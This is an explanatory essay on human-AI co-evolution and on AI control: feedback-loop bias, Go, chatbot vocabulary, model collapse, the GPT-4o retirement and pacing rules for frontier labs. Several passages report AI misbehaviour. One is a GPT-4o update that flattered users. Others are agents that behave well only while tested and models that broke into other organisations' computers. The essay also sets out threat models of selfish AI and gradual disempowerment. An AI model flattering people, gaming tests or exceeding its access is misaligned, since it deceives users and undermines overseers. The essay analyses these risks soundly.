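If people build machines for profit, as Butler described, then what people want determines which machines get built. Machines that talk to people, teach them or choose what they read can also change what people want. Researchers increasingly call this two-way influence co-evolution, but the term is useful only if it excludes some relationships between people and machines.

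### What counts as co-evolution

The biologists Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven made the term "coevolution" widely known in 1964 with a study of butterflies and the plants their caterpillars eat. Some plants evolved poisons that kept most insects away. A few butterflies then evolved a tolerance for a poison, which gave their caterpillars food that other insects could not eat. Plants with a new poison then had an advantage, and the process could start again.

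Co-evolution is therefore change in two populations in which each alters what succeeds in the other. Several familiar relationships meet only half of this test:

- In **one-way adaptation**, only one side responds. Arctic foxes evolved thick fur because of the cold, but their fur has no effect on the weather.
- In **tool use**, a carpenter becomes more skilful with a hammer that stays the same. Over centuries toolmakers do redesign hammers, so a long history of tools can pass the test even though one carpenter's career does not.
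- In **domestication**, farmers select the cows that give the most milk. This becomes co-evolution if the cows also change which farmers do well, as happened where dairy farming favoured adults who could digest milk.

Co-evolution can occur in mutualism, where both partners benefit, and in parasitism, where the parasite benefits at its host's expense. Saying that people and AI co-evolve therefore does not imply that the process is good for people.

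People change through culture and institutions: the words they use, the skills they learn, and the rules of their schools, firms and governments. Human genes change far too slowly to matter here, since a human generation takes 25 to 30 years, while ChatGPT is four years old and companies replace their models within months. Models change because developers train new versions and choose which to keep, so people and models can co-evolve even if the models don't reproduce on their own.

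### Choices, data and models

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. The paper concentrates on recommenders, the programs that suggest videos, products or driving routes. A platform records its users' choices and uses them to train its recommender. The recommender's suggestions then influence the users' next choices, which become data for the next round of training.

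Librarians and friends have long made recommendations, but a platform makes them to nearly all its users, records each one and the response to it, and can retrain its recommender with little human oversight.

Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation that shows how such a loop can go wrong. Each day, a program sends police officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime, and the crimes they find there become new data for the program. If two districts have equal crime but one starts with slightly more on record, the officers keep returning to that district, and the records seem to confirm the program's predictions. The researchers corrected this by making officers less likely to return to a district as its discovered crimes entered the data.

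This loop can keep escalating even if the residents' behavior stays the same, because only the records have to change. A feedback loop therefore counts as co-evolution only if the people change as well.

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, extend the idea from online choices to culture in general. They argue that machines now affect all three processes by which culture evolves. **Variation** is the supply of different ideas and practices, and machines add new images, designs and game strategies to it. **Transmission** is the passing of ideas from one person to another, and chatbots now take part in it when they explain things to students. **Selection** makes some ideas more common than others, and recommender systems influence it by determining what people see.

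Selection also works in the other direction, because people choose among machines. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a separate evolutionary process in which human preferences shape how machines behave. Machine culture counts as co-evolution only where both kinds of selection happen and affect each other. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how closely cultural change resembles genetic evolution.

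### The loop in numbers

A simple model shows when mutual influence settles down and when it grows without limit. Suppose people start with a bias H₀, such as a tendency to misjudge something in one direction. A model trained on their judgments has α times the bias they have at that time. After using it, people have their original bias plus β times the model's bias. In each round, then,

new human bias = H₀ + αβ × (previous human bias).

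If α is 1.2 and β is 0.5, a starting bias of 1 develops as follows.

| Round | People's bias | Bias of the model trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 2.49 | 2.99 |

The human bias stops growing when a further round would leave it unchanged, which happens at

H₀ / (1 − αβ).

Here αβ is 0.6, so people end up with 2.5 times their original bias. If αβ were 0.9, they would end up with ten times their original bias. If it were 1 or more, the bias would grow without limit, because each round would add at least as much as the one before. In practice, the bias would eventually reach a maximum, because a person can at most misjudge every case.

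Either side can weaken the loop. If the developer halved α, or users halved β by relying less on the model, αβ would fall to 0.3 and the bias would settle at about 1.4 times its original size. People might also react against the model, which would make β negative. If β were −0.5, their bias would settle at about 0.6 times its original size.

The formula leaves out people's other experience, which may correct them. It also assumes that α and β stay the same and that the developer trains each model only on people's latest judgments.

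### Bias in faces, dots and photographs

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that measured both steps of the loop. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

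The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and showed it new groups of faces. It classified 65% of them as more sad. Fifty new people first judged faces alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In later trials, they saw the model's answer after giving each of their own, and their "more sad" answers rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block. They gave each answer before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

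When people took the place of the model, the bias did not grow significantly. Part of the difference came from what participants believed about the source of the answers. Those who saw the model's answers but thought they came from a person reached only 55.3% by the last block. People also changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person.

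These results give rough values for the formula. The bias rose from about 3 points in people to 15 in the model, so α was about 5. The model's 15-point bias then moved people by about 6 points, so β was about 0.4. The product of α and β is about 2, which would mean that the bias grows without limit.

That conclusion would be too strong, because α depended heavily on how inconsistent the human answers were. When the researchers took correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the model learned a 3% bias, so α was 1. With random labels and the same slight tilt, it classified every group as more sad. A model that has little real pattern to learn can improve its predictions by always guessing the more common answer. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, the bias would settle at about 1.7 times its original size.

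In another experiment, people estimated what share of dots was moving to the right. A biased program made their estimates more biased, but an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. The loop can therefore also spread better judgment. The formula doesn't include this possibility because it doesn't allow a model to reduce people's original bias.

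Glickman and Sharot also tested the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. People who briefly saw such pictures then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

Despite the paper's title, none of these experiments completed the loop by training a second model on data from the people whom the first had changed. The researchers tested people soon after exposure, and the effect may fade over time.

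### What Go players learned

Evidence from the board game Go covers a much longer period. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and programs of similar strength soon became available to everyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a very strong program to compare each move with the best alternative.

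The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then improved sharply. Players also departed from recorded sequences earlier in the game. Moves that continued a known sequence improved by about 0.6 points on the researchers' index, while new moves improved by about 1.1. New moves had been clearly worse than familiar ones before 2016, but most of that gap disappeared afterwards.

Several results suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Move quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's move. It rose after the twentieth move, when nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's moves.

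A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes of improvement, such as better training methods. *Computers and chess masters* reports a natural experiment that helps rule them out. Players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a less dramatic change. Beheim studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early twentieth century had transformed the opening without computers. The two studies are compatible, because players can begin a game in the old way and still play the next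 50 moves better.

Go also shows that people can learn from machines without influencing later ones. The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and people then learned from AlphaGo. But its successors learned from scratch by playing only against themselves, so improvements in human play could not influence them. Beheim adds that these programs still arrived at many of the openings people preferred, so similar play is not proof of mutual influence.

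### Whether machine discoveries last

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was gone. Their 1,155 participants chose paths through networks in which each link gained or lost points. The best strategy, which most people avoid, was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points.

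The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were programs. Players in later generations could see how well several members of the previous generation had done, then choose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a program.

Only one of 600 participants in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In the populations that included machines, 90% of the first learners chose to learn from one. People in nine of those 15 populations kept the strategy through every later generation, and people in the other six lost it. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people imitated an AI's solution but later learners did not adopt it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*.

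The 2025 experiment suggests that the results differ because people keep a machine's discovery when they would rarely find it themselves, can learn it from one another, and can see that it works better. Scientists use AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes without learning to make such predictions themselves, so they cannot learn the skill from one another. AI discoveries may therefore make people more skilled in some cases and more dependent on the machine in others.

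The influence in this experiment ran only from machines to people. The programs were present only in the first generation and never learned from later players.

### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

Researchers have a better chance of finding a complete loop in language, because chatbots learn from human text and people then talk to chatbots. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched unscripted speech for words that ChatGPT favours. A revised version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026.

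To find words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, the researchers used OpenAI's models to polish texts written by people and counted which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top. They then compared how often each word appeared in podcasts with an estimate of how often it would have appeared without ChatGPT. The estimate combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

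In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected (margin of error 22% to 63%) between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, although the evidence was strong for only 13 of them. The effect was weaker elsewhere, and "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether conversation with a chatbot could cause such a change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures on their own. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

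The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. By then journalists and social media users had made the word notorious as a sign of machine writing. OpenAI's later models also used it much less, which Yakura and colleagues interpret as a reaction by the company.

If they are right, a model changed how people spoke, people began to object to the word "delve", and the developer changed the model in response. In terms of the formula, β turned negative and the company then reduced α. But GPT-4o became free to use at about the time the word peaked, so people may have said "delve" less partly because they read it less. Other words that ChatGPT favours, including "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common.

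### Models trained on the output of models

As AI text fills the internet, developers may also train new models on the output of old ones instead of text written by people. Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

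Rare facts and expressions tend to disappear first when models learn from text generated by earlier models. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and the next model learns from 1,000 generated sentences. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the expression has disappeared, later models cannot learn it from this text. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain facts and expressions that are far rarer. *Social Physics* (2026) connects this kind of loop with linguistic diversity and the visibility of small cultures, which supply less of the text.

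The main reply is that developers keep their old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, quality fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. In their simplest mathematical case, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, reaching ten times its first value after ten. If developers keep everything, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its first value. Experiments with text, images and molecules supported this.

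The same remedy limits the growth of bias in the feedback model. If half of the training data is always people's original judgments and the other half is their latest ones, then with α at 1.2 and β at 0.5 the bias settles at about 1.9 times its original level instead of 2.5 times.

This reply relies on human language as an independent check on the models, but Yakura and colleagues report that people now pick up the models' vocabulary. Text from before November 2022 is free of ChatGPT's influence, although it cannot teach a model about later events. Newer human text is still useful, but developers cannot assume that it is independent of the models.

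### One direction or both

The table separates the two directions of influence. They form a closed loop only if a machine changes people and those changes then alter a new version of the machine.

| Evidence | From machines to people | From people to machines | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police simulation | Officers go where the program sends them | Their reports retrain the program | Yes, but only in a simulation |
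| Judgments of faces | People learn the model's bias | Human answers train the model once | No |
| Go since 2016 | Professionals play better | Early AlphaGo learned from human games, later programs did not | No |
| Network game | People keep the machines' strategy | None | No |
| "Delve" in podcasts | People adopt the word, then drop it | OpenAI's later models use it less | Probably, but the causes are uncertain |
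| Model collapse | Not tested | Human text trains only the first model, unless developers keep it | Only between models |

Researchers have good evidence that people influence learning machines and that learning machines influence people, but very little evidence of the complete loop. Pedreschi and colleagues explain that to study the loop, researchers would need to know what a platform recommended, how users responded, and how the company retrained its system on those responses, round after round. Companies rarely publish such data. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) recommends measuring the effects again after every retraining. It also warns that users in a control group often interact with users who receive the recommendations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the recommendations.

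A small laboratory test would be much easier. Researchers could repeat the experiment with faces, train a second model on the people who had used the first, and continue for five or six rounds. That would show whether the bias stabilizes or keeps growing, at least for one simple task.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a hard case for the definition. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some because they regarded GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite new campaigns to keep it.

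For human attachment to count as selection, it must have affected which models lasted, and later models must have inherited something as a result. The first condition holds, since protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. The evidence for the second is OpenAI's statement that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, though the company had an interest in telling disappointed customers this. If the statement is true, users helped preserve some of GPT-4o's style in later models, even though they failed to save the model itself.

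OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This probably understates how many liked it, because only paying customers could select it and a newer model was the default. Still, the company could remove it without losing many customers, so selection in its favour was weak.

Users' ratings had already changed GPT-4o's behavior more directly, without any campaign. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update whose training gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company concluded that the ratings had weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

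But co-evolution requires more than selection by customers. In 1985 Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe within three months because customers hated the new one, but people and the drink were not co-evolving. GPT-4o's case differs only if the model also changed what people wanted or how they behaved.

There is some evidence that sycophantic chatbots influence people in ways that reinforce the sycophancy. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic answers are common across leading models. Such answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, but increased their trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it. If developers then train models on those preferences, the approval that flattery earns leads to more flattery. This could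 happen without GPT-4o having any wish to survive.

Attachment therefore acted as selection, weakly on GPT-4o itself and perhaps more strongly on the style of its successors. It is less certain that this was co-evolution, because nobody has shown that using GPT-4o changed the campaigners' preferences and that those changed preferences then shaped later models. Users' preferences also affected the models through OpenAI's decisions, much as buyers' preferences affect dogs through breeders' decisions. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, for example, even though users' ratings had favoured it.

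## Whether people would stay in control

OpenAI was able to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users because the company still decided which models to keep. People control AI only while somebody can make such decisions and has a reason to make them in other people's interest. Some researchers fear that competition will favour AI systems that resist control, and others fear that even obedient systems could leave governments and companies with little need for ordinary people. Two biologists ask whether people and AI could merge into one evolving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread slowly enough for people to keep control.

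### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition could produce dangerous AI even if nobody wants it. His first premise is that AI meets the three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Companies adapt AI agents to different jobs, build new models with the methods and data of old ones, and drop those that do badly. Resemblance between versions is enough, so the systems don't have to copy themselves.

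The next premise is that competition rewards selfish traits. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information spread at the expense of others, regardless of the system's intent. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy them. Systems that are hard to switch off also tend to stay in use longer. The last premise is that AI will eventually surpass people at almost everything, and by then people could no longer correct the result of this competition.

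Natural selection also produces cooperation, as among bees or vampire bats, so AI might evolve to cooperate with people. Hendrycks replies that trading favours makes sense only while each side has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and AI systems far more capable than people might likewise cooperate with each other rather than with people.

A harder objection is that developers and buyers select AI models much as breeders select animals. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves by choosing which animals had puppies, and developers can likewise reject disobedient models. Buyers have reason to do the same, since a company does not want its accounts run by an agent that steals.

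Hendrycks answers that breeders who compete choose whatever keeps them competitive, and that on this view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This goes too far, because it doesn't distinguish OpenAI's decision to release the flattering update from its decision to withdraw it. But competition sometimes leads breeders to choose badly. Bulldog breeders favoured the flat faces that won prizes, and many of their dogs struggle to breathe.

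A simple calculation shows when breeding gives way to natural selection. Suppose half of all agents are strict about the law and half are lax, and the number of lax agents grows 10% faster each month because they earn more. After two years, about 91% of agents are lax. Now suppose inspectors find and remove a share c of the lax agents every month. The ratio of lax to strict agents then changes each month by a factor of

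1.1 × (1 − c).

The lax agents' share of all agents shrinks if inspectors catch more than about 9% of them a month. If laxity made agents spread twice as fast, inspectors would have to catch more than half of them a month.

Breeding works as long as the unwanted trait is easy to detect and brings little advantage. It fails if the trait is so profitable that companies won't give it up, or if customers depend too much on a system to stop using it. Unwanted traits are also likely to become harder to detect. Training cannot remove every form of deception, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. If AI systems take over the testing, people will no longer control the breeding.

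In 2026 developers still chose which models to release, as breeders choose which animals to breed. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But developers did not see everything their agents did in time to prevent the break-ins. Anthropic also already relied on Claude models to rate how much of its research Claude led.

Hendrycks mainly proposes reducing the competition through agreements between companies and between countries. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would jointly restrain any member that sought too much power. He concedes that the result would be catastrophic if the group turned against people.

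### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if machines are not selfish. It starts from the premise that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of the three can run without human work and thought. Its next premise is that AI could remove this need for people. Deliberate steering would then weaken too, since people without wages would have less to spend and nothing to gain by striking.

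The state shows how this could happen. Most governments get most of their money from taxing their citizens, so they gain when citizens are educated and productive. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime taxes by $15,000. The treasury then has a financial reason to fund schools, even if the finance minister doesn't care about children. If AI reduces the extra tax to $4,000, schooling loses the treasury money, and schools stay open only if voters insist. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens.

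A government also needs people to enforce its orders. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, partly because their own relatives may be in it. The obedience of machines is part of the danger here, because they would not refuse. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it began.

Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the rules could become so complex that people would need AI to understand them. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. No one would have to plan to take power away from citizens. Each ministry would adopt AI because it is cheaper or rival states have adopted it.

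The usual proposal for an economy without jobs is for the state to tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave citizens dependent for their income on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the absolute case, they cannot meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A comparison with oil states supports only the relative case, since several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power.

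*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who were losing their livelihoods might strike, riot or elect a government that closed data centres. They might do so while the industry still needed human workers to build its chips and power stations. Opposition to data centres was already strong in 2026, when AI was still far from replacing most workers.

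Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies can use their growing profits to influence politics and public opinion, so the institutions people would use to resist would be weakening at the same time. Their answer explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would fail in every country.

Another objection is that people can keep political power after the economy stops needing their work. Pensioners in rich democracies have a great deal of power, but they live under governments that workers fund and staff, and many of those workers are their children. Norway is a better test of the tax argument. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and remained a democracy afterwards, which suggests that institutions can survive a change in how the state is funded. But Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and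 police, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed none of them.

### A new kind of individual

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual, an idea summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Such a change would be a major evolutionary transition, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit and natural selection acts on the whole. The cells of plants and animals arose this way when two microbes joined. One became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and can no longer live alone. Similar transitions turned single cells into many-celled organisms and solitary insects into colonies.

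Rainey and Hochberg start from the premises that people and AI are becoming dependent on each other and that competition could favour groups in which the two work together more closely. Eventually, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information and coordination. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), which reprints the opening of their paper, describes this AI as "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function".

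The last premise, that selection would come to act on people and AI as a unit, requires more than people depending on AI. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. They already vary, because people use AI in different ways. But they don't reproduce as a unit, since people have children without copying an AI, and companies train new models on their own schedule. They also don't pass on their organisation, since a child doesn't inherit her parents' chatbot and will use whatever companies sell when she is old enough.

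Rainey (2026) largely agrees, saying in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that language models broadly fit the description of AI that persists and improves without reproducing. Such AI can change which people or groups do well, but it doesn't make the combination of people and AI reproduce. He sees two ways this could happen: AI lineages that replicate could form partnerships with people, or children could inherit AI as part of their upbringing.

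Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested how the second might work. Parents' devices could pass their algorithms to their children's devices, and society could require everyone to carry one. He describes an experiment with bacteria that shows how outside rules can make selection act on a partnership. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria, otherwise identical, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, the colour of an equal mixture, and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds the selected communities still contained both colours. When the researchers chose communities at random instead, the green bacteria, which grew slightly faster, took over every well.

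Researchers chose which bacterial communities would reproduce and copied them, so a society would need similar rules before selection could act on people and their AI together. Selection would also take much longer, since 35 rounds took the bacteria 70 days but 35 human generations take about 900 to 1,000 years. Competition between societies could work faster, but societies copy each other's technology, so a successful combination of people and AI would not stay with the society that developed it.

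The main objection to Rainey and Hochberg's idea is that dependence does not make two things one individual. People have depended on farming for thousands of years without forming a single individual with their crops. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* accepts that most inventions, including tools and language, change human evolution without creating a new individual. Rainey replies that clear criteria are useful because a real transition might at first look like the spread of another tool. This is a reason to study the question, but it is not evidence that such a transition has begun.

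A transition might also not keep people in control. Hochberg, in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions led to more stable forms of life although the parts lost autonomy. That stability may not reassure people, who would be among the parts. Mitochondria survive because cells need them, but they don't control what an animal does. The new individual might not have a mind of its own either. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that it would need further organisation to count as a cognitive individual.

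### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people would stay in control starts from the premise that inventing a technology, turning it into products and spreading it through society are separate stages. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides based on their essay, uses software as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Early users make simple apps with it, and people adapt only later to having software made for their personal needs. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that testing a model does not show whether the products are useful.

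Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that this delay gives people time to notice and correct problems. They also think people can control machines that outperform them, as a crane driver controls a machine much stronger than any person. Companies can limit an agent's permissions, monitor it and switch it off, even if its goals do not perfectly match theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of such supervision. They also expect companies to want supervision, because an agent that ignores instructions is a bad product.

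Here they disagree with Hendrycks and with Kulveit and colleagues, who expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to those without it. Who is right depends on whether oversight prevents losses larger than its cost. It may well do so in banking or medicine, where mistakes are expensive and somebody is legally liable. Companies have less reason to pay for oversight where mistakes are cheap or other people bear the cost.

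*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor draw too much from slow diffusion. The impact of AI may be gradual at first, but that doesn't mean AI resembles earlier technologies. Steam engines also spread slowly, but they never helped to design better steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI doesn't have to resemble steam engines in every respect, as long as people have time to correct their mistakes. Experience can test whether they have enough time.

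The events of 2026 give their view some support. OpenAI's agents still failed at many research tasks. After its September incident, the company stopped the models, fixed the flaws and started again, much as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. None of the year's break-ins caused serious damage.

But slow diffusion could not have prevented the break-ins, because models entered other organisations' computers during tests, before any customer had to adopt anything. AI companies also use their own inventions first, so they have almost no delay between invention and use, as Claude's fast-growing role in Anthropic's research suggests. The view of AI as a normal technology is therefore more convincing for schools, hospitals and ordinary offices than for the companies that build AI.

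### Obedient machines in an economy without human work

A thought experiment helps to separate these positions. Suppose that AI systems never copy themselves and always obey their owners. People still own everything and vote, but the economy no longer needs their work.

Hendrycks's argument would apply only in part. Selection could continue without copying, because owners would still keep or imitate the most successful systems. But it could not produce disobedience, because the example assumes that the machines obey. The remaining danger would come from owners who gave ruthless orders and drove more scrupulous competitors out of business. Kulveit and colleagues would expect most people to lose influence anyway, because the machines would obey companies and ministries that no longer needed people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

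Rainey's analysis predicts that people and AI would not form a new individual, because the combination would not reproduce. AI could still affect which groups of people did well. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably doubt that an economy with little work for people could arise soon, because they expect people to have work supervising AI. If it did arise, their position suggests that people could keep control through ownership, law and elections.

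| Position | Would most people lose influence? | Observation that would support the position |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favours selfish AI | Only if ruthless owners win | In real markets, disobedient AI spreads most where competition is strongest, despite efforts to remove it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, although every machine obeys | Governments ignore voters more often as they need less human work |
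| Major transition | Not through a merger | Children inherit their family's AI, and groups that do this outgrow others |
| Normal technology | Not necessarily | Voters and supervisors still overrule AI-run organisations when this is expensive |

To tell whether gradual disempowerment or normal technology is the better account, researchers would need to observe a decision in which voters wanted something that the state or the owners of AI opposed. Suppose citizens in several countries voted for a large tax on computing, with the revenue shared equally among them. If governments that still relied on human workers and soldiers collected the tax, while highly automated governments avoided collecting it, this would support Kulveit and colleagues. If both kinds of government collected it, this would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

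A comparison between countries could mislead, because governments that already ignored their citizens might automate faster. Following the same countries before and after they automated would be better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest collecting figures such as the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers would have to start collecting them before most of the change had happened.

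## Rules inside one country that could slow or steer development

A government can do a lot to slow AI development on its own territory because it can inspect companies, fine them and close their data centres. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes that Congress base a law on five principles: risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing, which means requiring better safeguards for more capable models. The first three would mainly help the government learn what companies are doing, while the last two would directly restrain them. All five would apply only to frontier companies, and Congress has enacted none of them.

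### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes barring a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend this waiting period, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic already voluntarily follows a 14-day version.

A company that takes 180 days to produce each generation of models produces about 2.0 generations a year (365/180). If the wait added a full 60 days to each generation, the company would produce about 1.5 a year (365/240).

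The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model would let them work g times as fast as the old one. In 60 days with the old model, they do what would take 60/g days with the new one, so they lose only

60 × (1 − 1/g) days.

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | Days lost | Days per generation | Generations a year |
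|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 12 | 192 | 1.9 |
| 2 times | 30 | 210 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 54 | 234 | 1.6 |

A waiting period therefore delays research only slightly while each new model is a modest help, but by close to the full 60 days when the new model does most of the research. This suits a rule meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also gives people who doubt AI will greatly speed up research less reason to object.

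AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a much stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a new generation came out every six months, researchers would always work one or two generations behind the best model. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society more time to respond.

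Critics of Amodei's version think the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, and calls even that optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would delay development by 84 days, and six of 60 days by just under a year, even if all other work stopped during the waits. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposals would still let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

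Companies could also evade the rule by improving a model in many small steps, so that no version counts as much more capable than the last, or by describing capability research as safety research. Inspectors would have to see what staff use a model for and decide which tasks count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could learn to do this, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit.

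### Capability thresholds

Under a threshold rule, a company must stop when its models reach a certain level of ability and may continue once its safeguards are good enough. In Amodei's version, a regulator could block the training or use of a model that passed the threshold without matching improvements in safety. He would let an expert agency set the numbers. A company with strong safeguards might lose no time, while one whose safeguards never caught up would have to stop permanently. The rule therefore rewards safety work, unlike a fixed waiting period.

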